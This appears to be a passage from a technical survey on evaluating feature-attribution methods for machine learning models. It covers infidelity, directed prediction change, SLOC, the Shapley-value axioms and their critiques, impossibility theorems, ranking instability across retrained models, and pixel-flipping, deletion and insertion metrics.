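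Weiss Haddad and colleagues used a single-removal test on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with five removable parts, such as the beak and the tail. For each image, the test computes the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the parts. The score is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average correlation, so an average of zero scores 0.5. On a ResNet-50 network, the methods scored between 0.54 and 0.61, which corresponds to average correlations of only 0.08 to 0.22. On a vision transformer, the average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.58.

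The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates metrics that check whether larger attributions go with larger changes from metrics that check whether the amounts match exactly. Correlations are of the first kind, so they can support a claim that one group of features matters more than another. Supporting a claim that a group accounts for $150 of an insurance premium requires a test of the amounts.

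### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. They also allowed any kind of change to the input, so the tester can add noise or use several baselines as well as remove features. Their measure is called infidelity:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features, φ is the attribution, and E is the average over the random choice of I. The product I·φ multiplies each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature and adds up the results, which gives the predicted drop in score. The rest of the formula subtracts the observed drop and squares the difference. Lower values are better, and zero means every prediction was correct.

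The attributions in this formula have to be slopes, since the formula multiplies them by changes in the features. For contributions, which are already amounts of output, the formula needs a mask z that has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for every other:

infidelity = E[(z·a − (f(x) − f(x with the marked features removed)))²]

Mixing up the two formulas gives wrong results. In the three-feature example, occlusion's contribution for x1 is 6, which is already the correct drop in the output. The first formula would multiply this by the change in x1, which is 2, and predict a drop of 12.

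Applying the mask formula to the table of drops gives the infidelity of each attribution in the example. When one feature is removed at random, integrated gradients is off by 3, 3 and 0 for the three features. The squared errors are 9, 9 and 0, so its infidelity is their average, 6.

| Features removed | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 6 | 0 | 12 |
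| Two at random | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| All three | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Which method scores best depends on the choice of perturbations. Occlusion is perfect for single removals but the worst of the three for the other perturbations. Equal division is the best for pairs, even though it uses only the function's total. Shanklin and colleagues note that, in infidelity, the attribution only supplies the predicted change, while the tester specifies the distribution of perturbations. An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of that distribution.

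### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

For a given distribution of perturbations, Yeh and colleagues derived the attribution that minimises infidelity. It is a least-squares regression in which the changes to the features predict the change in the score:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

The matrix I Iᵀ contains the products of the changes for every pair of features. Its average has an inverse only if the perturbations vary enough to separate the features' effects. If the tester always removes every feature, every complete attribution is optimal, so there is no unique solution.

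Yeh and colleagues showed that several existing methods are optimal for particular perturbations, apart from a multiplication by the features' values in some cases.

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Setting all features to the baseline | Any complete attribution |
| Removing one feature at random | Occlusion |
| Changing one feature by a tiny amount | Gradient |
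| Removing random sets, with the weights used for Shapley values | Shapley values |

This makes it hard to use infidelity for a neutral comparison of attribution methods. In their image experiments, Yeh and colleagues removed square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when the surrounding pixels remain. On MNIST, the attribution optimised for square patches had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for Shapley values and 1.88 for integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 2.27, 5.78 and 16.03. Yeh and colleagues expected this result, since their attribution minimises the quantity the test measures. When they used the perturbations that define Shapley values, Shapley values had the lowest infidelity.

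An optimal attribution can credit a feature that the model ignores. If all seven sets in the three-feature example are equally likely, the least-squares solution is (3.75, 3.75, 0.75). Its infidelity is about 3.2, compared with 5.1 for integrated gradients. Removing x1 and x3 together lowers the score by 6, but x1's attribution alone predicts a drop of only 3.75. Adding 0.75 for x3 brings the prediction closer, and the improvement on such pairs outweighs the error when x3 is removed alone.

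Published infidelity scores also depend on how the tester scales the attributions. Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by its best-fitting factor before computing its infidelity. This allows comparison between methods with different units, but it hides errors in the overall size of the attributions. In the example, integrated gradients has an infidelity of 6 for single removals, but doubling its attributions to (6, 6, 0) lowers the score to 0. Infidelity without this scaling is a better test of attributions that will be used as amounts.

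Comparing infidelity scores between models is also risky, because infidelity has the squared units of the output and a smoother model is easier to approximate with one number per feature. On MNIST, using the gradient as the explanation for both networks, infidelity was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for one trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes designed to fool it.

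Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained classifiers on images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions from four methods and guessed which half each model used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution optimised for removing halves of the image. With the gradient, the smoothed gradient and integrated gradients, they were right 47%, 50% and 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Methods with higher accuracy had lower infidelity, but each method received only 32 answers, so the steps from 47% to 50% to 53% are one answer each. The optimised attribution also had an advantage, because its perturbations separated exactly the two halves that people had to choose between.

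### What smoothing does

SmoothGrad averages the attributions from many slightly altered copies of an input. This can make them more faithful, even though the copies are different inputs, as a toy function from Yeh and colleagues shows. At the point (20, 11.9), the function equals 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the second feature appears to have no effect. But raising that feature by 4 increases the function to 18. The gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the inputs change, and smoothing over a large area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

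They also proved a bound on the infidelity of a smoothed attribution:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) × average infidelity of nearby attributions

C1 is small when the model responds similarly to perturbations of neighbouring inputs but those inputs' attributions predict the responses badly. C2 is at most 1, and smaller when the neighbours' errors cancel out. If the factor in front of the neighbourhood's average infidelity is below 1, smoothing brings infidelity below that average. The bound is useful only if C1 is below ¼, since otherwise the denominator isn't positive.

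On MNIST, smoothing reduced the infidelity of the gradient from 4.12 to 1.84 and that of integrated gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. It had almost no benefit on ImageNet, where the infidelity of integrated gradients fell from 0.24 to 0.23. When Yeh and colleagues smoothed more on MNIST by averaging over a wider area, infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

### A cheaper test for slopes

Estimating infidelity takes many runs of the model, because each random perturbation needs its own run and small samples give noisy results. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used 640 perturbations per image to evaluate attributions for a network that classifies skin lesions. With fewer perturbations, uncertainty in the estimates made it difficult to tell the methods apart.

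Their alternative, directed prediction change (DPC), uses no random sampling. It replaces features with their average values in 20 steps, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest, and records how the score changes at each step. This takes 40 runs of the model, and its median computing time was almost ten times shorter than infidelity's.

Unlike the older prediction change metric, DPC accounts for direction. A positive slope means that the score should rise if the feature increases and fall if it decreases. Replacing the feature with its average can increase or decrease it. The older metric treats a fall in the score as the correct result whenever a highly ranked feature is replaced, so it penalises a correct slope if the replacement increased the feature. DPC corrects for this by multiplying each change in score by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the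 change to the feature.

Linear models are a good check because their gradient is known to describe their slopes correctly. The gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers on the older metric, but well above the other methods on DPC.

Iselborn and colleagues argue that DPC measures the same property as infidelity for small changes, but their evidence is mixed. They compared 4,744 configurations of seven attribution methods on skin images and credit records. Good attributions have low infidelity and high DPC, so a negative correlation means the two metrics agree. They analysed LIME separately because it had so many configurations. For the other methods, the Spearman correlations ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across four models. For LIME they were −0.83, 0.70, −0.07 and −0.64, so the metrics clearly disagreed on one model. Iselborn and colleagues blame outliers and the narrow range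 of the infidelity scores.

There are also reasons to expect DPC and infidelity to disagree. The paper's version of infidelity added small random noise to the features, while DPC replaces features completely. DPC also uses only the order and signs of the attributions, so multiplying them all by 100 leaves it unchanged. It is less accurate for images, where each step changes many pixels at once and their directions can conflict. DPC takes little compute and can check whether slopes point in the right direction, but it doesn't replace a test of their size.

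### Fitting attributions to parts of an image

Weiss Haddad and colleagues proposed soft local completeness (SLOC) in response to the weakness of completeness. The method turns a test of this kind into a way of computing attributions. When the rest of an image is blacked out, the model's response to the visible region is the class probability minus the probability for a black image. The region's completeness gap is the difference between that response and the sum of the attributions inside the region.

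Testing a region by keeping it can give a different result from testing it by removing it. In the three-feature example, keeping only x1 gives a score of 0, but removing only x1 lowers the score by 6. For complete attributions, though, the error for keeping a region is always the same size as the error for removing everything else.

Their example is a photograph of a great grey owl. The model's response is 0.8 for the full image and for each of three versions with different parts blacked out. The attributions in each version's visible region should therefore add up to 0.8. If no attribution is negative, the entire 0.8 must be assigned to the central stripe that is visible in every version, which contains the owl. These conditions don't determine how to divide the 0.8 within the stripe.

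SLOC applies the same idea to 1,000 random masks made of square patches. It records the model's response to each masked image, starts from a random attribution map, and adjusts the map over 500 steps to reduce the loss

L = 1/(2M) × Σm (1/|m|) × (r(m) − a·m)²

where M is the number of masks, r(m) is the response to the region that mask m leaves visible, a·m is the sum of the attributions in it, and |m| is its number of pixels. Dividing by |m| spreads each correction over the region, so that a large region does not cause a large change in every pixel. Two further terms in the loss favour maps that are smooth and have few large values.

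The gaps can't always reach zero. Weiss Haddad and colleagues show an image with two copies of the same bird, one in each half. The response is 0.9999 for the whole image and more than 0.99 for either half alone. Attributions that matched both halves would add up to almost 2, about twice the response to the whole image. SLOC's attributions are a compromise and highlight both birds.

On benchmarks that remove or reveal pixels in order of credit, SLOC generally did better than the 14 methods it was compared with. For example, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a small vision transformer, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 54.0 for SLOC and 42.0 for the best competitor. On ResNet-50, however, integrated gradients had a better deletion score than SLOC (7.76 compared with 8.32, where lower is better).

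Part of this success may come from the fact that SLOC learns from images with blacked-out patches, since these benchmarks also black out pixels. One variant selects the map with the best insertion-minus-deletion score for each image, so its result on that measure is not independent evidence. SLOC's overall lead was smaller on the FunnyBirds benchmark, which removes whole parts of a bird and where the model is trained on images with such removals. The scores there were 0.78 to 0.73 on ResNet-50 and 0.88 to 0.87 on a vision transformer. Measuring the completeness gap on masks that SLOC had not used would test the central idea more directly.

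### Giving up the exact total

SLOC allows errors in the total to fit the parts better. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach while keeping several rules of fair credit, including equal credit for interchangeable features. It drops completeness and also linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their attributions.

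Their methods approximate the model's output for every set of known features with a constant plus one number for each feature in the set. They choose the constant b and the attributions to minimise

(ΣS |b + Σi∈S ai − v(S)|^p)^(1/p)

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. With p = 2 this is ordinary least squares, which gives an established attribution called the Banzhaf value and still satisfies linearity. Larger values of p put more weight on the sets with the worst errors, and as p goes to infinity only the largest error counts.

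Allowing a free constant changes the best fit in the three-feature example to (3, 3, 0) plus a constant of −1.5, so x3 no longer gets any credit. The errors are still 1.5 for every set, because no choice of numbers can account for the interaction. The attributions also don't always add up to the correct total. For a product of three features with a score of 6 and a baseline score of 0, least squares gives each feature 1.5, for a total of 4.5 instead of 6.

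Li and colleagues tested the methods on small tree-based models for 12 tabular datasets. They added features in order of credit and summed the model's outputs along the way, so a higher result means that the features that raise the output came earlier. Nonlinear methods that don't keep the exact total had the best result on eight datasets. A nonlinear method that keeps the exact total was best on two, and a linear relative of the Shapley value was best on the other two. The margins varied widely, from 27.27 against 24.53 for the best linear method on one dataset to 3.38 against 3.37 on another. Because the test uses only the order of the features, it can't show whether the attributed amounts are more accurate.

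## Can attributions obey the rules of fair credit and still rank inputs wrongly?

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features, so researchers add rules about the shares. Most of these rules come from game theory, where a coalition is a group of players who cooperate. For a model, a coalition is a set S of features whose values are known, and its value v(S) is the model's output given only those features. SHAP averages the output over the unknown features, while other methods set them to a baseline.

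| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If features i and j always add the same amount to a coalition that contains neither, then ai = aj. |
| Dummy | If adding feature i never changes a coalition's value, then ai = 0. |
| Linearity | The attributions for the model f + g equal the attributions for f plus those for g. |
| Consistency | If a model changes so that feature i adds at least as much to every coalition as before, then ai does not fall. |

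The dummy rule is also known as the null-player property and, confusingly, as "sensitivity", which has nothing to do with sensitivity-n.

Equal division breaks the dummy rule, as the three-feature example showed, and it also breaks consistency. For x1 + x2 at the input (2, 4), with a zero baseline, equal division gives each feature 3. If a developer deletes the x2 term, x1 still adds 2 to every coalition, but its share drops from 3 to 1.

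### Why only Shapley values satisfy the rules

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of sharing credit satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every possible v. The three-feature example shows how the proof works. With f = x1·x2 at (2, 3, 5) and a zero baseline, a coalition is worth 6 if it contains both x1 and x2, and 0 otherwise. The dummy rule gives x3 zero, symmetry gives x1 and x2 equal shares, and completeness makes each share 3.

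Adding a second product gives f = x1·x2 + x1·x3. By the same reasoning, the new term is worth 10, so x1 and x3 get 5 each. Linearity requires the attributions for f to be the sum of the two sets of shares, (8, 3, 5).

Any v is a constant plus a sum of all-or-nothing terms like these. Each term has a set of features T and an amount dT, which may be negative, and it pays out only when every feature in T is known. The rules split each amount equally among the features in its set, so the attribution of feature i has to be

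ai = Σ dT / |T|, summed over every set T that contains i

This is the Shapley value, which equals the average over orders described earlier. Peyton Young later proved that consistency can replace the dummy and linearity rules. Lundberg and Lee used a version of this result to argue for SHAP.

People treat Shapley values as the definition of fair credit mainly because each rule sounds like something any fair method should satisfy, and only Shapley values satisfy them all. But they are fair credit only if v measures what the user wants to know, and they satisfy the rules whatever v measures.

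Dropping one of the rules allows methods other than Shapley values. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that drops linearity but keeps completeness and the dummy rule. It needs only 2n + 2 coalition values for n features, where exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ, and it often agrees closely with SHAP. For x1·x2·x3 + x4, with every feature equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the Shapley values are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1. ESENSC gives 0.375 to each of the first three features and 0.875 to x4, so x4 loses an eighth of its credit to a product that doesn't include it.

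Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and a form of symmetry, yet it disagrees with Shapley values on min(x1, x2). This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only methods that use only coalition values, and integrated gradients uses slopes.

### Reasonable rules that conflict

A small change in the wording of one rule can make it incompatible with the others. Taimeskhanov and Garreau study a strong version of symmetry, which requires two features to get equal credit whenever swapping them never changes the function, even if their current values differ. For x1 + x2 at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, completeness, dummy and linearity give credits of 3 and 1, but strong symmetry would require 2 and 2, because swapping the features doesn't change the sum. They prove that this conflict arises for any class of models that includes step functions of a single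 feature. The usual, weaker version of symmetry avoids it by requiring equal credit only when the two features also have equal values.

A local version of the dummy rule, which would give zero credit to any feature that makes no difference near the input, also fails. Suppose a model's only feature is x1, and the model returns 1 if x1 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. At x1 = 5, small changes to x1 don't affect the output, so the local rule gives x1 no credit. But with a baseline of −5, completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1, so x1 must get a credit of 1. A complete method must therefore sometimes credit features that have no effect near the input.

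Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives each feature an attribution equal to the model's slope in that feature times the feature's change, plus a remainder. If the attributions also respond smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's maximum curvature. Such methods can therefore disagree widely only when the model is far from linear.

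### An irrelevant feature with the largest Shapley value

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can rank features wrongly even when they are exact. They compare the values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

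One of their functions can be read as a loan model that approves applicants with a job if their salary is high, and applicants without a job if their savings are high. The model rejects an applicant with a job, a low salary and high savings. The job and the low salary are enough to guarantee rejection, and no other minimal set of features is, so savings are irrelevant to this decision. If all combinations of values are equally likely, the Shapley values are −¼ for the job, −⅜ for the salary and +⅛ for savings. Savings get some credit despite being irrelevant, but they still rank last by magnitude.

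*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example where the irrelevant feature ranks first. The classifier has four features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. The input is (0, 0, 0, 0), so the output is 0.

Fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this output whatever x1 is. If any of the three is free, setting it to 1 while x1 stays at 0 changes the output to 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x2, x3, x4}, and x1 is irrelevant.

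The Shapley calculation starts with no features known. Three of the 16 possible inputs give an output of 1, so the average output is 3/16. Learning that x1 is 0 leaves eight inputs, of which three give 1, so the average rises by 3/16, to 3/8. The table shows the average change for each number of features already known. By symmetry, x3 and x4 have the same changes as x2.

| Features already known | Change from learning x1 | Change from learning x2 |
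|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| Two | 1/4 | −1/12 |
| Three | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.172 | −0.120 |

The Shapley value of x1 is the largest in size, although x1 is the only irrelevant feature. The calculation is correct. The four values add up to −3/16, which is the model's output (0) minus its average output (3/16), and they satisfy all the other rules.

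Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. That percentage makes the problem sound more common than it is, since their totals imply that it affected at most 10% of the inputs across all functions. An irrelevant feature had the largest value for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, and for about 0.16% of all inputs. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

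The problem also occurs in larger functions. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such examples exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) includes another proof that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score.

### What does "relevant" mean?

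One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. In the loan example, savings decide the outcome for every applicant without a job, so they are not a dummy feature. Learning only that an applicant has high savings raises the chance of approval from ½ to ¾. SHAP correctly includes this effect, but savings are a poor explanation to give an applicant who has a job, because the model did not use them in that case.

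Relevance is also a limited standard for ranking because it is a yes-or-no property, so it can't show which of two relevant features matters more. It also requires a guarantee over every combination of values, including combinations that never occur, so a feature can be relevant only because of an applicant who could not exist.

Another reply is that readers should consider the signs of the values. In the four-feature example, x1 has a positive value and the others have negative ones, so someone listing the features that pushed the output down to 0 would correctly list x2, x3 and x4. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x1 plays no part in either producing the prediction or changing it. Their count also includes cases that signs can't explain, since in 12% of the functions an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign for at least one input.

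Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that using Shapley values to explain models is fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argue instead that the flaw is in how SHAP assigns values to coalitions, and that Shapley's formula can be kept.

They illustrate the fault with a model that has two features and a numerical output:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
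|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), knowing x1 is enough to guarantee an output of 1. SHAP nevertheless gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of ¼. Learning x1 raises the average from ¾ to 1 if x2 is unknown, but lowers it from 1¼ to 1 if x2 is known, and the two changes cancel. (Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. Their example actually needs a smaller tolerance, because 1 and 1½ are exactly 0.5 apart.)

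Their correction gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, and applies Shapley's formula to those values. In the four-feature example, only coalitions containing x2, x3 and x4 have a value of 1, so those features get ⅓ each and x1 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adds that the method works for any model where one can decide whether a coalition guarantees the prediction.

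The corrected scores have drawbacks. They add up to 1, whatever the model's output is, so they can't divide a $600 increase in an insurance premium into dollar amounts. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They can also be much harder to compute. For some types of Boolean circuit, an efficient algorithm exists for ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist.

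Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that takes less computation. It values a coalition by how often the prediction stays the same when the other features vary. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified software did so for none. However, this version does not guarantee a correct ranking. In the four-feature example, it only reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so x1 still has the largest absolute value.

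Using a single baseline instead of averages doesn't reliably help either. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the baseline for the four-feature classifier, x1 gets ¼ and the other features get −1/12 each. With (0, 1, 1, 1), x1 gets 0 because it has the same value in the baseline and the input.

### Can attributions predict the effect of a change?

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would help (recourse), and a hospital may ask whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark (a spurious feature). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing on such questions.

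One feature is enough to show why. Suppose two loan models use only income, and both give a score of 0.2 at the baseline of zero and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $50,000. Model A's score keeps rising with income, while model B's peaks at 0.8 when income is $30,000 and then falls. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.4 in both cases, but a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B.

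Models that behave identically near the applicant can also get different attributions. Suppose a third model matches A near $50,000 but scores 0.9 at zero income. The attribution becomes −0.3, although a raise helps exactly as much as it does under A. The attribution depends on the model's score at the zero-income baseline, which can be almost anything without affecting the model's behaviour near the applicant.

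Linearity extends this argument to many features. If a model is a sum of terms, one for each feature, then linearity and completeness together fix each feature's attribution as the change in its term. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution for a feature.

Their main theorem is about rules for interpreting an attribution, such as "a positive number means that an increase would help". Call the rule's sensitivity its lowest chance of a correct answer among all models where an increase helps, and its specificity the lowest chance among all models where it hurts. The theorem states that

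sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1, with ½ for each. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- **The baseline.** At least part of it must lie outside the range of changes in question. For SHAP, a single training example outside the range is enough.
- **The models.** The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces that bend away from the input. Large enough ReLU networks qualify.

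This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for trained models than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family of models where errors are common on average. One member is f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is a/4 − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between ½ and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a general range of 25% to 50% for this family when the baseline averages zero. A baseline close to the input can produce far fewer errors.

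They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded what the model did, and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether they identified the features with unusually large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because it changed single pixels.

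As the investment example showed, a small change to an input with a large contribution may have only a small effect, but people still use contributions to predict the effects of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The result does not apply in some cases. For linear models, all the standard methods recover the effect of a change. For small enough changes to any smooth model, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the user can change the feature and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that testing enough random changes will find any sizeable effect, provided the model's steepness has a known limit. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether ten watermark pixels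 affect the output. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

### Correlated features and retrained models

So far the model has stayed fixed. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can also change which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model with income and debt-to-income ratio, which are often strongly correlated. With one random seed SHAP may rank income first, and with another it may rank the debt ratio first. They consider a feature's overall importance across many inputs, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and ask for a ranking with three properties:

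- **Faithful:** it agrees with the importance of the features in each model.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose income matters more than the debt ratio in model A, but retraining produces model B, in which the debt ratio matters more. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, it must also place income above the debt ratio for model B, so it isn't faithful to B. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

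The argument applies only when retrained models rank the features differently, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. If one of two correlated features predicts the outcome much better, every retrained model may rank it first. Caraker and colleagues prove that reversals are inevitable when the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Each order is then equally likely. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

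In boosted trees, a small accident of training can make one of two correlated features more important than the other. The first tree splits on one feature, which leaves less for the other to explain in later trees. With a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues' idealised formula predicts that the first feature will be 5.3 times as important as the other. When they counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the formula greatly overstates the effect.

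DASH trains many models with different seeds and averages their SHAP importances, so that differences caused by the seed tend to cancel. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped 18.7% of the time for single models and 3.7% for averages over 25 models.

The drawback of averaging across models is that it leaves interchangeable features tied. A group of five such features has 120 possible orders, and averaging doesn't favour any of them. With a finite number of models the averages are never exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test and report a tie when the difference is too small relative to its variation across models. Ranking two features with close averages can also take many models. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measurements of tumour size still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping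 only at 50.

A tie is also only a partial solution. It never puts the less important feature first, but it leaves out the difference in importance that the model has. Caraker and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness requires a ranking to reproduce every such difference, so no single ranking can be faithful to both A and B, even if ties are allowed. Averaging therefore works only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning of never reversing the order of two features.

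Whether stability justifies this drawback depends on how the attributions are used. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease gains little from a ranking that changes with the random seed. But a lender has to explain the decision of the model it used, and an average over 25 other models may highlight features that model hardly relied on. For explanations of a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the ranking is unstable.

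## Does removing the top-ranked inputs change the output most?

Many uses of attributions need only the order of the features. For example, a lender that has to state its main reasons for a rejection needs only the top-ranked features. A direct way to check the order is to remove features from the top down and measure how the model's score changes. If the ranking is correct, the first removals should lower the score the most.

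### Pixel flipping

Researchers first ran this test on images whose pixels had only two possible values. They flipped pixels to the other value in order of attribution, which gave the test its name, pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares one at a time with random colours, starting with the highest attribution. They called this order "most relevant first". If x(k) is the photograph after k replacements, the result is

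AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σk (f(x) − f(x(k))), with k running from 0 to L

AOPC, or "area over the perturbation curve", is the average drop in the class score over the first L replacements. A high value is good when testers replace the top-ranked inputs first. Testers can also start at the bottom of the list, or "least relevant first". The early replacements should then have little effect, so a low AOPC is good.

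Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets, replacing 100 squares in each photograph, or about 16% of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets and the plain gradient had the lowest. (Sebastian Bach, a co-author, was also first author of the paper that introduced LRP.) On one dataset, the gradient's ranking did worse than a random order. The classifier had learned from a different collection of scenes, and the researchers suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs.

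An AOPC is hard to interpret without a comparison such as the random order. In a cluttered scene with evidence for the class almost everywhere, even a good ranking can't score much higher than a random one. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes comparing an explanation's quality with that of its inverse, and reports that this makes the evaluation statistically more reliable. For a ranking, the natural inverse is the same list in reverse order.

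### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, continued the removals until nothing was left of the image. Their deletion score comes from four steps:

1. Record the probability of the predicted class for the original image.
2. Set the N pixels with the highest attributions to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat with the next N pixels until the image is black.
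4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so a low deletion score is good. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of attribution. A good ranking then makes the probability rise quickly, so a high insertion score is good.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a photograph a fireboat probability of 0.9. The four quarters of the photograph contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a black quarter contributes nothing. Removing the quarters in that order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each removal covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area is the sum of four strips, each with a width of ¼ and the average height of its two ends:

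¼ × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.3125

Removing the quarters in the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the area rises to 0.5875.

If insertion also started from a black image, the correct ranking would have an insertion score of 0.5875. This equals the area for removing the least relevant quarters first, because showing only the top k features is the same as removing all the others. Insertion therefore tests which features are enough to produce the output, and deletion tests which features are necessary for it.

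Petsiuk and colleagues used the two scores to evaluate their own method, RISE, which darkens random parts of an image thousands of times. It gives a pixel a high attribution if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel stays visible. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

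They also wrote that the scores were better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, an older network, because ResNet-50 is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four methods they compared had lower (better) deletion scores on VGG16, probably because a less confident model starts with a lower probability, which leaves less area under the curve. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC tracked a network's accuracy during training, so that measure also depends on the model. It is safest to compare attribution methods on the same model and images.

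*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where they bring in more secondary evidence. It treats deletion as the better test because deletion starts near the original image and insertion starts far from it. But the later steps of deletion are also far from the original, and they count towards the area under the curve.

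### Keeping or removing only the top features

For text, researchers often skip the full curve and remove or keep the top k words, or a fixed percentage of them. This gives two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k features)

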